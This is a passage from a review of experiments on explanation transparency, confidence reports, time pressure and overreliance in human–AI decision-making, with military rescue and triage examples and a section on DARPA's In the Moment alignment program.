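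With the more transparent display, the hit rate rose from 88% to 94% and the time to make a correct decision fell from 18.0 seconds to 13.5. People who saw only the final scores got fewer hits with the less reliable recommender than with the more reliable one, a sign of disuse. That difference disappeared when people could also see how the scores were calculated.

It did not help people catch more errors. People who saw the calculation correctly rejected 76% of the wrong plans from the less reliable recommender, but only 65% of those from the more reliable one. Without the calculation, people using the more reliable recommender caught 67%, so transparency had not made them noticeably worse. These rates are rough, because each of those people saw at most 12 wrong plans. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that participants scrutinised the display less when the recommender was usually right, but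 without eye-tracking they could not rule out that people had looked at it and failed to understand it.

Transparency may also help less when a system acts on its own. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, transparency helped people supervise automated components of a simulated plant in two experiments. A third experiment, in which the automation took over whole procedures, did not reproduce this benefit. A display that helps an officer judge one recommendation might therefore be of little help once the officer has delegated a night's missions to the system.

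### 200 missions with a fallible recommender

The 2024 study by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft shows most clearly what transparency and confidence reports each contribute. In it, 131 students completed 200 missions each, choosing one of two uncrewed vehicles each time. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Each mission weighted these factors differently, and hazards such as rain on a vehicle's path could change its scores.

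A recommender proposed one of the two vehicles, and participants had up to 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other. The recommender was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked a relevant hazard or miscalculated its effect. After every mission, participants learned whether the recommendation and their own choice had been right.

Each participant completed 100 missions with a low-transparency display, which showed how the recommender had weighted the three factors, and 100 with a high-transparency display. The second display added bar charts of each vehicle's scores, with symbols for the hazards included in the calculation. If the recommender had overlooked rain, the rain symbol was missing from the chart. Some correct recommendations contained harmless errors, so participants couldn't simply reject the advice whenever they saw a mistake.

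The table shows the results for the 64 students who received no confidence reports. The last row shows the result of applying the team-accuracy formula to the group averages.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 85% | 91% |
| Correct-rejection rate | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Team accuracy | 81.8% | 86.5% |

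High transparency made people faster and more accurate and lowered their reported workload. Nearly all the gain in accuracy came from accepting correct advice more often. Over 100 missions, participants accepted about 68 of the 75 correct recommendations with high transparency, compared with 64 without it, and caught about 18 of the 25 wrong ones with either display. Sensitivity, which measures how well people tell correct advice from wrong, rose because they agreed more often without letting more errors through.

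It is a little surprising that they did not catch more errors, since the evidence was on the screen. Perhaps the charts made it easy to confirm that one vehicle had the better scores, while finding a missing symbol meant comparing the charts with the map.

In 20 practice missions without the recommender, the students had chosen correctly about 83% of the time and taken about 14 seconds. With low transparency, the recommender saved them time but did not make them more accurate. They were more accurate with high transparency than in the practice missions, though they would probably have improved with practice anyway.

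This sort of benefit grows as the software improves, unlike the benefit of explanations that help only when the software is wrong. If the students kept the same habits with a recommender that was right 90% of the time, high transparency would raise team accuracy from about 84% to 89%. But accepting every recommendation would give 90%, so telling the students to trust the software would work slightly better than showing them the charts.

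### Why the confidence reports cancelled out

The other 67 students also saw a confidence report, the system's estimate of how likely its output is to be correct. This differs from a level 3 forecast of success. For example, drone 2 might have only a 30% chance of finding the pilot but still almost certainly be the best drone to send.

The recommender displayed its confidence as "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which the researchers taught participants to read as 90% and 60%. These reports were accurate, and each appeared in half the missions. Even so, participants who saw them did not differ significantly from those who didn't in accuracy, speed, workload, trust or perceived usability.

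The students had not ignored the reports. They accepted more advice when confidence was high, and were slower and more sceptical when it was lower:

| Per 100 missions | "Highly confident" | "Somewhat confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and wrong recommendations | 45 correct, 5 wrong | 30 correct, 20 wrong |
| Hit rate | 91% | 87% |
| Correct-rejection rate | 64% | 74% |
| Correct decisions (calculated) | 44 of 50 | 41 of 50 |

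When the system reported high confidence, people accepted more of its correct advice but missed more of its errors, and lower confidence had the opposite effect. Across both kinds of mission, people made about 85 correct decisions out of 100, compared with 84 in the group without reports. The reports changed how readily people accepted advice but barely changed how well they could tell correct advice from errors (*d′* was 1.80 for high confidence and 1.87 for lower confidence).

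Moving the cutoff this way should in principle help a little, because people ought to check less when the advice is more likely to be right. Signal detection theory implies that someone with a *d′* of 1.9 and a perfectly placed cutoff would make about 86 correct decisions without the reports and 88 with them. The students were close to the best cutoff when confidence was lower, but too sceptical when it was high. Accepting every "highly confident" recommendation would have given them 45 correct decisions instead of 44.

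A confidence of 60% is also hard to act on. With two options, the advice is still more likely to be right than wrong, so the figure alone is no reason to reject it. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft contrast this with an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in which pilots used an aid for decisions about ice on the aircraft. When the aid's confidence was low, it was right only 25% of the time, so pilots were usually correct to reject its advice. Pilots who saw its changing confidence were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. However, many of the pilots who saw its confidence always rejected low-confidence advice, even when it was right.

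Confidence reports might help more when people have other work to do. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft point out that graded alarms, which distinguish a possible danger from a definite one, improved performance in studies where participants had a second task. The students in their own study had only one task and could check each recommendation.

The researchers had also expected confidence reports to work better alongside high transparency, because low confidence would prompt participants to look more closely at the charts, but they found no sign of this. With or without the fuller charts, participants missed more errors when the recommender reported high confidence. An officer is therefore most at risk when the software reports high confidence in a wrong recommendation, perhaps because it lacks information that matters to the decision.

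### Checking confidence against outcomes

The students could rely on the stated percentages because the researchers had set them in advance. With real software, somebody has to check them. The usual method is to group past cases by reported confidence and compare each group's confidence with the share of cases in which the software was right. The reports are calibrated if the two match. For example, when the software reports 90% confidence, it should be right nine times out of ten.

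Suppose the rescue software has made 100 recommendations, 70 in clear weather and 30 in fog, and reports either 90% or 60% confidence each time:

| Reported confidence | Right in all weather | Right in clear weather | Right in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48 of 60 (80%) | 38 of 40 (95%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| 60% | 30 of 40 (75%) | 25 of 30 (83%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |

The software is overconfident by 10 percentage points when it reports 90% and underconfident by 15 points when it reports 60%. The average gap, weighted by the number of cases, is 12 points. This average is called the expected calibration error. A squadron might try to correct the reports by relabelling 90% as 80% and 60% as 75%.

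That would correct the average, but the officer would still learn nothing from the reported confidence on foggy nights, when it would be most useful. In fog, the software is right half the time whatever confidence it reports. With only twenty cases, the true figure behind the 50% could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%, but even 73% is far below 90%. Testers therefore need to check calibration separately for each condition that might matter, which takes many more cases than checking it overall.

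Good calibration isn't sufficient either. Software that reported 78% confidence every time would be perfectly calibrated over these 100 missions, because it was right 78 times, but its reports wouldn't help the officer tell a good recommendation from a bad one. To be useful, reported confidence has to be high when the software is right and low when it is wrong, and it has to add to what the officer already knows. The 2024 experiment made the second condition easier to meet, because the researchers assigned confidence levels at random within the correct and the wrong recommendations. Real software may be least confident about problems that people also find obviously hard, and they would then learn less from its reports.

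### Warning users about a model's limits

A simpler approach is to tell people about a system's weaknesses before they use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried this with 418 members of the British public in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. Each participant judged 15 predictions by a model that screened photographs for skin cancer. For every case, they saw a cancer score, a heat map and a reliability score, which measured how closely the image resembled the model's training data.

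Participants received one of five introductions. The most basic had no example predictions, and others included confident examples, unconfident ones or both. The fullest also disclosed that small changes in a photograph, such as a slight blur or rotation, could change the prediction a lot. Ventura and colleagues then compared participants' trust ratings with the model's actual performance.

The disclosure affected ratings of individual predictions inconsistently, and only in comparison with the most basic introduction. It had no reliable effect on general trust in the system. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either, which is unsurprising because only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses.

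The set of cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their case-by-case trust was calibrated, and the introduction only about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience with a system matters more than advance information. The figures may exaggerate the difference, because if everyone gave ratings of about 70% whatever they saw, people whose set happened to contain about 70% correct predictions would look well calibrated and the others would not. The cases explained about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves, and the introduction about 5%.

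The content of the warning probably matters too. A participant who knows that blur can change a prediction still can't tell whether it changed this one. A warning about fog is more useful to the rescue officer, who can look outside and see whether there is any.

### Letting operators choose

If people skim explanations they did not ask for, they might read them more carefully after requesting them. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, using much the same vehicle task with a recommender that was right 80% of the time. In two experiments, 73 and 88 students did some missions with low transparency, some with high transparency and some where they could choose the level.

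Participants chose high transparency in 39% of missions in one experiment and 43% in the other, although it added no waiting time and little clutter. Between a sixth and a quarter of them never chose it. Being able to choose made them no more accurate than being assigned either display.

The 73 students in the experiment asked for extra information more often when a mission looked difficult, but not significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Choosing by difficulty seems sensible, but it requires people to recognise a hard case before they have seen the reasoning, and a mission can look easy because the operator and the software have overlooked the same hazard.

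High transparency also failed to improve sensitivity significantly in either of these experiments, even when it was not optional. Tatasciore and colleagues therefore pooled six of their own experiments. On average, high transparency raised hit rates and sensitivity, sped up correct decisions, lowered workload and increased trust. It also made people more inclined to agree with the recommender and did not change how many wrong recommendations they rejected. The experiments all used one kind of task and mostly inexperienced participants, so trained operators might use the displays differently.

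## What happens to explanations when time is short

The students in these vehicle experiments usually had 24 to 30 seconds to judge each recommendation and nothing else to do. Officers may have less time, or several other jobs at once. Researchers have run only a few experiments under such conditions, mostly with civilians. The results suggest that a well-designed display still improves decisions when people have 12 seconds, but that people make worse decisions when rushed, with or without the display, largely because they accept more wrong advice.

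To benefit from an explanation, an operator needs time to read it, compare it with the situation and do something different as a result. At the rescue desk, reading the three facts about Drone 2 takes 8 of the 20 seconds. If checking the weather report takes another 5 seconds and choosing between the other two drones takes 10, the total is 23 seconds, and even an officer who does everything right runs out of time. An officer who stops after the three facts has read only reasons to send Drone 2.

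Accepting advice is quicker than rejecting it because the officer only has to find the stated reasons plausible. Rejecting it requires noticing what the reasons leave out and then finding a better option. If this is right, a shorter deadline should lower the rate at which officers reject bad advice more than the rate at which they accept good advice.

Time can run short in several ways. A decision may have a hard deadline, after which an option is lost, as when Drone 2 no longer has the fuel to turn back. When the workload is heavy, the decision may have no deadline, but reading an explanation takes time away from the radio. People also hurry when nothing forces them to, perhaps because the advice looks right or because more cases are waiting. Shortening an explanation could help with a deadline or a heavy workload, but it will do little for someone who was not going to read it.

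### Twelve seconds instead of 25

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject a recommender's advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send. With 12 seconds, people used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. A more transparent display improved accuracy, trust and perceived usability, but it did not reduce the harm from the shorter deadline.

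The fuller display could still have helped people in a hurry. In an invented example, people with the basic display decide correctly 85% of the time when they have 25 seconds and 80% when they have 12, while people with the fuller display decide correctly 90% and 85% of the time. The fuller display would be well worth installing, because people would do as well with it in 12 seconds as they did with the basic one in 25. But the shorter deadline would still lower accuracy by five percentage points with either display.

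Twelve seconds is tight for this kind of task, since correct decisions took 11 or 12 seconds on average in the similar 2024 experiment, which had a 25-second limit. A 12-second limit would cut short many of the slower decisions, which were probably the harder ones. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports that people also caught fewer of the recommender's errors under the shorter deadline, which fits the idea that rejecting advice takes longer than accepting it.

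Salatino and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments to put military personnel under this kind of deadline. Thirty-six cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels played drone operators and decided whether to attack. They had 15 seconds to decide in some blocks and 4 in others, and if they ran out of time, the next scenario began. After they had read the scenario, an AI sometimes recommended a choice without giving reasons.

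The participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified and in 2% of those where it was clearly wrong. In morally difficult scenarios, where an attack endangered civilians or infrastructure and holding back could endanger allied troops, they attacked 60% of the time. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of the deadline or the AI on these rates.

The AI may still have influenced people's decisions. The paper does not report how often they followed its advice, and if the advice led some people to attack and others to hold back, the average could stay the same. Participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions, by about 6 points with AI advice and about 2 points with the shorter deadline, on a scale from −100 to 100.

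### A clock that only applies pressure

Many deadlines allow people to run over. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked online participants to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules to each patient's symptoms. Some participants saw a clock that counted down from 60 seconds for each patient. It turned red at zero and kept running, so they could take longer. A second clock showed the time left in the whole session.

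The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an effective but second-best one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. It was 70% accurate, with second-best recommendations counted as half correct. Each recommendation came with a short explanation, such as the patient's low blood pressure, which the participant could check against the rules.

In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with the clocks or without them. Some saw the AI's advice immediately, while others had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing the advice. The table leaves out another group that got a random mix of arrangements. In each cell, the first figure is for people without the clocks and the second is for people with them.

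| | Accuracy | Seconds per patient | Share of flawed recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice first | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Own judgement first | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

Out of 100 recommendations, 40 were wrong or second-best. People who saw the advice first followed about 16 of those 40 without the clocks and about 24 with them, a statistically significant increase. Swaroop and colleagues call following such advice overreliance.

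Accuracy hardly fell, though. People working alone under time pressure scored only 51%, well below the AI's 70%, so someone with no time to check was better off accepting the advice. Some of the extra "overreliance" was therefore a sensible response to time pressure. The danger is that people may respond the same way when the AI is much less accurate than usual. In fog, the rescue software's advice is right only half the time, and being in a hurry does nothing to alert the officer to the drop in accuracy.

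When the AI recommended a second-best medicine, its explanation was true and easy to verify, because the medicine did work. But to discover a better one, the participant had to work through the other options, which is the effort the AI was supposed to save. Similarly, a commander who confirms that Drone 2 has a thermal camera still doesn't know whether Drone 3 would be better.

Everyone who received advice also received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations increased overreliance or limited it. The pressure made people work faster than the time limit required. Those who saw the advice first took an average of 41 of the 60 seconds allowed. They may have been trying to treat as many patients as possible before the session ended.

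An earlier experiment with 159 people alternated five-minute blocks with and without the clocks. Overreliance rose from 51% to 56% with the clocks, but the increase was not significant, perhaps because people who had worked against the clock kept working quickly after it was removed. If the same happens in military training, officers who practise only against the clock may hurry even when they have time to think.

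### Explanations that compete with other tasks

A pilot with no fixed deadline for reading an explanation may still have three other things to watch. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2026), Vogl, Atchley and colleagues studied this situation at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. Twenty-four Army aviators, averaging about 2,600 flight hours, completed four 10-minute sessions on a desktop simulator. They had to keep a moving circle on target while managing fuel, answering radio calls and responding to warning lights within five seconds.

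Automation could take over any of these tasks and performed them at 80% to 85% of a perfect score. The software estimated the aviator's workload from the tasks in progress to decide when automation would help. In "voluntary" sessions it suggested a change by colouring a switch, and the aviator chose whether to accept. In "forced" sessions it turned the automation on and off by itself.

In half the sessions, labeled "transparent", an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds that triggered a change, and let the aviators adjust some of the rules. The panel showed the state of the automation and why it took over a task, but not the reasons for a combat recommendation, so the results may not carry over to an officer who is judging advice.

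The table gives some of the averages. Higher figures are better in the rows for multitasking, comprehension and forecasting.

| | Plain, forced | Plain, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Comprehension of the situation (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
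| Forecasting what comes next (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Gaze time on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display increased workload and made multitasking less efficient, but their figures support this poorly. The conclusion rests on a statistic that combines ten measures, and the aviators' own ratings, pupil size and heart activity did not differ significantly between displays. Multitasking efficiency and performance on the warning lights did differ, but the published averages for both are better with the transparent display, so either the signs in the table are reversed or the conclusion is.

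The same problem affects forecasting, which was better with the plain display according to the text, but the averages show the opposite. The finding that comprehension was lower with the transparent display is more reliable, because the text and the table match. Most of the drop came from the forced sessions, where comprehension fell from 0.70 with the plain display to 0.57 with the transparent one. When aviators controlled the automation, it fell only from 0.85 to 0.82.

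Voluntary handover had the clearer benefit for comprehension, but part of this may be an artefact of the test. One comprehension question was which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and people who had operated the switches themselves would find this easier to remember.

Vogl and colleagues also report that voluntary handover improved trust. They base this mainly on where the aviators looked, since the trust questionnaires showed no significant difference. The aviators spent less time watching the fuel task while it was automated if they had chosen the automation themselves. This could well reflect greater trust, but aviators who can choose will also tend to automate a task when they feel able to leave it alone.

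The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence for letting aviators control handovers, but weaker evidence that a panel of reasons overloads them. Overload is still plausible, because DARPA's XAI program also found that the effort of interpreting explanations could hurt performance, and Tatasciore and colleagues cite earlier work in which transparency did not offset the burden of a second task.

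### Haste that nobody imposes

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) planned to compare styles of explanation in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, but found that many participants barely looked at the explanations. The 283 online participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice, with no deadline at any stage. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases (73%).

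In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and any explanation that came with it. The researchers had hidden an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one of the explanations, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation missed it. They had little reason to read closely, because the case was the easiest of the set and the AI's suggestion matched everyone's first choice. In general, participants spent about half as long on the suggestion when it matched their first choice.

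Reading for longer did not seem to help. Final choices made in less than two seconds were correct 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took more than 20 seconds. People probably took longer over harder cases, so this does not show that reading did any harm, but the explanations do not seem to have made up for the difficulty.

Written explanations took about four times as long as seeing the suggestion alone, and they were persuasive. Among people with no experience of AI who disagreed with its suggestion, those who read a written explanation switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time when it was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong. Treating these as hit and false-alarm rates gives a *d′* of only about 0.1, so these people could barely tell good advice from bad. For people who had used AI before, *d′* was about 0.4. These figures are rough because each person had only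 a few such disagreements.

Psychologist Laura Marusich of the US Army Research Laboratory led a similar study of written explanations, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026). With no deadline, 320 online participants predicted people's incomes or students' results with help from a language model that was right between 67% and 76% of the time. Some saw only the model's prediction, and others also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

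The explanations did not improve accuracy. They led people to follow the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The more persuasive versions may also have slowed people down and made it harder for them to tell right predictions from wrong ones, although those findings came from exploratory analyses. The explanations were similar in length, so extra words probably did not cause the slowing.

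These explanations would take more time in practice than the measurements suggest. The text appeared word by word to encourage people to read it, and Marusich and colleagues started timing responses only when the last word was on the screen. At the average speed they used, a 60-word explanation would take almost 4 seconds to appear, a fifth of the time available to the rescue officer.

More time does not fully solve the problem either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated for longer rejected more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Higher stakes made people take longer, but they still tended to accept more wrong advice (the increase was not significant).

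In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, people could pay a small amount to check advice with a calculator. They checked more often and rejected more wrong advice when a mistake would be expensive. A more transparent display, however, reduced checking without making decisions more accurate. People may have treated seeing the system's reasons as a substitute for checking them.

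### The fastest format for cybersecurity analysts

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four kinds of explanation among people closer to a professional setting. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in security decided whether simulated alerts were real threats, harmless anomalies or false alarms, and an AI recommended an answer for each. Every participant judged four alerts with each kind of explanation, without a deadline.

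One version showed only a confidence bar. Another gave two or three sentences of reasons. A third gave counterfactuals (for example, the alert would have had lower priority if its source had not been on a list of known threats) and sliders for testing other possibilities. The layered version showed a confidence bar first, then the reasons if the user asked for them.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Seconds per alert | Self-rated workload (0–100) |
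|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| Counterfactuals | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Layered | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

Written reasons led to the fastest decisions, and the layered version led to the most accurate. At these rates, an analyst would get through 100 alerts in about 28 minutes with 29 mistakes using written reasons, or in about 32 minutes with 18 mistakes using the layered version. Avoiding 11 mistakes seems well worth the extra 4 minutes, unless an attacker can do serious damage in that time.

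Analysts who saw only a confidence bar had the least to read but did not decide fastest, presumably because they had to work out more of the answer themselves. Designers therefore can't judge how an explanation affects decision time just by measuring how long it takes to read.

The percentages for each format are less reliable than their precision suggests because they come from only 96 decisions. Everyone received an explanation, so the benefit of having one is unknown. Rajhans also does not report the AI's accuracy, so it is unclear whether the layered version helped people catch errors or only persuaded them to accept correct advice. Novices sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically.

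### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the explanations did for the operator. In the vehicle task, the charts did part of a calculation that participants would otherwise have done themselves. The Army aviators' panel described the automation but didn't track the target, manage the fuel or answer the radio for them. The written reasons in the online studies mostly interpreted facts that participants could already see. An explanation may save more time than it takes to read if it does some of the operator's work, but it is more likely to be a burden if it only adds information.

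A result in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, complicates this account. People were given extra information about the vehicles, with or without a recommendation. The extra information sped up decisions and lowered workload, but improved accuracy only when people also had a recommendation. Doing part of the calculation was apparently not enough to improve accuracy. People may have needed a proposed answer to compare the information with, even though they seemed to examine the information more carefully without one.

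Workload also matters, because someone who fully understands a display in a quiet room might not find it useful while handling radio calls. Participants in the vehicle experiments could give each recommendation their full attention, whereas the aviators had to look away from another task to read their panel.

People also differ in how well they can use the extra information. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) reports that transparency made decisions more accurate only for people who were better at controlling their attention. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiments, people who followed many flawed recommendations early on tended to keep doing so later. Personality questionnaires did not significantly predict who would do this, so a squadron would have to watch how its officers use the system.

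Some of the results seem to conflict only because the researchers measured different things. Swaroop and colleagues found a large increase in overreliance but little loss of accuracy, because overreliance is measured only in cases where the AI's advice is flawed. Which measure is more useful to a commander depends on how much harm following flawed advice would do. A small loss of accuracy might be acceptable in sorting cyber alerts but not in choosing targets near a hospital.

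### Remedies and their evidence

Designers have several ways to make explanations more useful in a hurry, but the evidence for them is uneven.

| Remedy | Main evidence | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter explanations | Rajhans: brief written reasons were fastest, but the layered version was more accurate; no deadline | 12 analysts and 12 graduate students |
| Explanations on demand | Tatasciore and colleagues: no more accurate than a fixed display | 161 students in two experiments |
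| Judging before seeing advice | Swaroop and colleagues: less overreliance under time pressure, but slower decisions | Online participants |
| Explaining before or after the mission | Charles River Analytics' *StarCraft II* study and Oregon State's review procedure: better understanding of an AI's weaknesses | Players and people who knew strategy games |
| Adapting explanations to the operator's state | Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments*: a proposed design, without an experiment | None |

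None of these experiments varied the length of an explanation under a fixed deadline, so they don't test whether shorter explanations help when time is short. The SAT model's designers suggested showing only the proposed action and its projected outcome in that situation. That seems sensible if the projection includes whatever is most likely to make the advice wrong, such as the fog at the rescue desk.

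The evidence for showing explanations only on request is mixed. In one of Tatasciore and colleagues' experiments, people reported a higher workload when they could choose how much information to see, perhaps because choosing was an extra decision. In an earlier study they cite, people who requested information as needed decided faster than people who had to step through all of it, with similar accuracy. The analysts' good results with the layered display are more promising, although its confidence bar gave them some information before they asked for more.

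Having people judge a case before they see the AI's advice has the best evidence of reducing overreliance under time pressure, but it takes longer. At the average speeds Swaroop and colleagues measured, people under time pressure would treat about 29 patients in 20 minutes if they saw the advice first, but only about 22 if they judged first. Judging first adds 14 seconds per case, which would be far too much for an officer with 20 seconds to make a single decision.

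Judging before seeing the AI's advice might be worth the extra time for some people and some cases. In an exploratory analysis, people who tended to rely too much on the AI got 70% on hard questions when they judged first, compared with 55% when they saw the advice first. People who relied on it less were no more accurate when they judged first. A system could in principle require a first judgement only from officers who need it, and only when its own confidence is low. Judging first would also add little time for an officer who has been watching the situation develop and may already have formed a judgement.

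Having operators make their own judgment before they see the AI's advice can go wrong if they then have too little time to reconsider. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and colleagues in which cutting the time for the final decision usually made people rely less on the AI. Presumably, people kept their first answer because they didn't have time to evaluate the AI's. This would protect them from wrong advice but also make them ignore good advice.

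Giving explanations in training, before the mission, is the only remedy that adds nothing to read during those 20 seconds. An officer who learned last month that the software chooses badly in fog needs only to notice the fog, much as the *StarCraft II* players acted on what they had learned about their helper. But training can prepare people only for failures that follow a known pattern. A software update could also remove an old weakness or introduce a new one, so officers would need some retraining after each significant change.

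Adapting explanations to the operator's state is the most ambitious idea and has the least evidence. Fernando and colleagues would use brain activity, heart signals and eye movements to estimate workload, stress and trust, and adjust the explanation to match. For example, an operator with a heavy workload would get a short summary. Doing so is sensible if the sensors can recognise overload. Vogl and colleagues thought live physiological signals were too noisy for this and instead estimated workload with a computer model of the tasks.

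Another of Fernando and colleagues' rules would be dangerous at the rescue desk. They suggest using corrective or reassuring explanations to restore trust when the AI performs poorly. But if the software is choosing badly because of fog, the officer should trust it less. A system that detected the officer's doubts and responded with reassurance would work against calibrated trust.

The experiments on shorter explanations, explanations on demand and judging first did not use military personnel. Salatino and colleagues tested cadets and officers under severe deadlines, but without explanations. Vogl and colleagues tested aviators with a display that explained automation. They recommend showing such information on demand or in training, which goes beyond what they tested. Researchers could run the missing experiment fairly simply by giving officers the same recommendations with and without explanations,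 under deadlines of perhaps 20 and 60 seconds, and reporting hit rates and correct-rejection rates separately.

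## Matching the machine's priorities to a human decision-maker's

Training before a mission can teach an officer where the software tends to fail. DARPA's In the Moment program (ITM) instead adjusts the software, and much of that work also happens before the mission. Researchers measure a person's priorities, steer an AI towards them, and test whether people are then more willing to delegate decisions to it. In one experiment, military medics usually preferred an AI whose priorities matched theirs to an unsteered one. That preference may well lead people to delegate more, but it is weak evidence that the AI should be trusted with the decisions.

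### Decisions without an answer key

Suppose two people with equally serious gunshot wounds reach a medic who has only enough blood to treat one of them. One patient was a bystander and the other started the shooting. Experienced medics may choose differently, and the outcome won't show which choice was right, because nobody can see what would have happened if the other patient had received the blood.

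DARPA's definition of a difficult decision includes expert disagreement, the lack of a right answer, and pressures such as short time, scarce supplies and conflicting values. Because there are no correct answers to count, DARPA's ITM program needs a basis for trust other than reliability. Instead of an error rate, *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) looks at human characteristics that engineers could build into an algorithm, such as risk tolerance and rule following.

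According to DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), the idea for a test came from medical imaging, where radiologists often disagree about exactly where an organ ends on a scan. Researchers compare the software's outline with the radiologists' outlines, and if it falls within their spread over many trials, they count the software as comparable to a human. ITM applies the same test to priorities. A drawback is that the software can pass more easily when the experts disagree more.

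DARPA also wanted users to be able to change the software's priorities. Developers of self-driving cars can fix the weight of each risk in advance because the rules of the road stay much the same. A commander's intent, however, may change during an operation. DARPA's 2022 solicitation gives two examples. Soldiers with little medical training could use software modelled on a group of trusted triage experts, and the senior surgeon in a combat hospital could have software tuned to that surgeon's own priorities. In both cases the software would make triage decisions without a person reviewing each one.

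### Putting priorities on a scale

ITM's researchers use the term "decision-making attribute" for a trait, separate from competence, that shapes how someone makes difficult decisions. To measure these attributes, they write short scenarios and ask the person to choose between a few options in each. DARPA wanted to use no more than hundreds of questions per domain, so that service members might one day answer them in the field.

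The program's main experiment, which McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, describe, used four attributes:

- Merit focus is how far someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation.
- Affiliation focus is how far someone ranks patients by their connection to the person's own military unit.
- Personal safety is how far someone puts their own safety first when triage becomes dangerous.
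- Search or stay is how far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating the current ones.

A simplified score with two of these attributes shows how researchers can compare a person with an AI. Suppose a medic scores 0.8 for merit focus and 0.3 for affiliation focus, on scales from 0 to 1. This medic cares a good deal about who was to blame and rather little about whose unit a patient belongs to. One AI scores (0.7, 0.4) and another scores (0.2, 0.9). The distance from the medic to the AI at (0.7, 0.4) is

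√[(0.8 − 0.7)² + (0.3 − 0.4)²] ≈ 0.14

and the distance to the AI at (0.2, 0.9) is about 0.85. The largest possible distance on these scales is √2, or about 1.41. Dividing each distance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives alignment scores of 0.9 and 0.4.

This score weights the two attributes equally, but the medic may not. An AI at (0.6, 0.3) and an AI at (0.8, 0.5) would both score 0.86, but the medic might not mind that the first pays a little less attention to blame and might strongly object that the second favours the unit more.

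DARPA's solicitation asked for a more complicated measure, a score nominally from 0 to 1 that compares an AI with the whole distribution of attributes in a group of trusted people. The more common the AI's attributes are in the group, the higher it scores. This avoids comparing the AI with an average that may resemble nobody in the group. If half the trusted medics were near (0.8, 0.3) and half near (0.2, 0.9), their average would be (0.5, 0.6). DARPA instead asked teams to match the largest cluster in the first phase and a single person in the second. But it expected the evaluators to supply only three to five trusted experts, too few to give more than a rough idea of a distribution.

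McVay and colleagues calculated alignment from behaviour, by comparing each participant's choices in the assessment with the AI decisions the participant later saw. They also report that the assessment predicted what people did in a less constrained virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated and evacuated patients. This suggests that the questions measure something real, although the slides give no effect sizes for these predictions.

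### Steering a language model

One of the program's early methods changed only the instructions to a language model. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, tested it on 62 triage scenarios written by cognitive scientists, who labelled each option as high or low on one of six attributes. In one scenario, an ambulance worker has just loaded a patient when the police say the patient is an armed robber. The shop clerk whom the robber shot is in equally serious condition, and the ambulance has room for only one of them. When the researchers told the model to value continuing care, it kept the robber on board. A model that follows an instruction to reward moral conduct should take the clerk instead.

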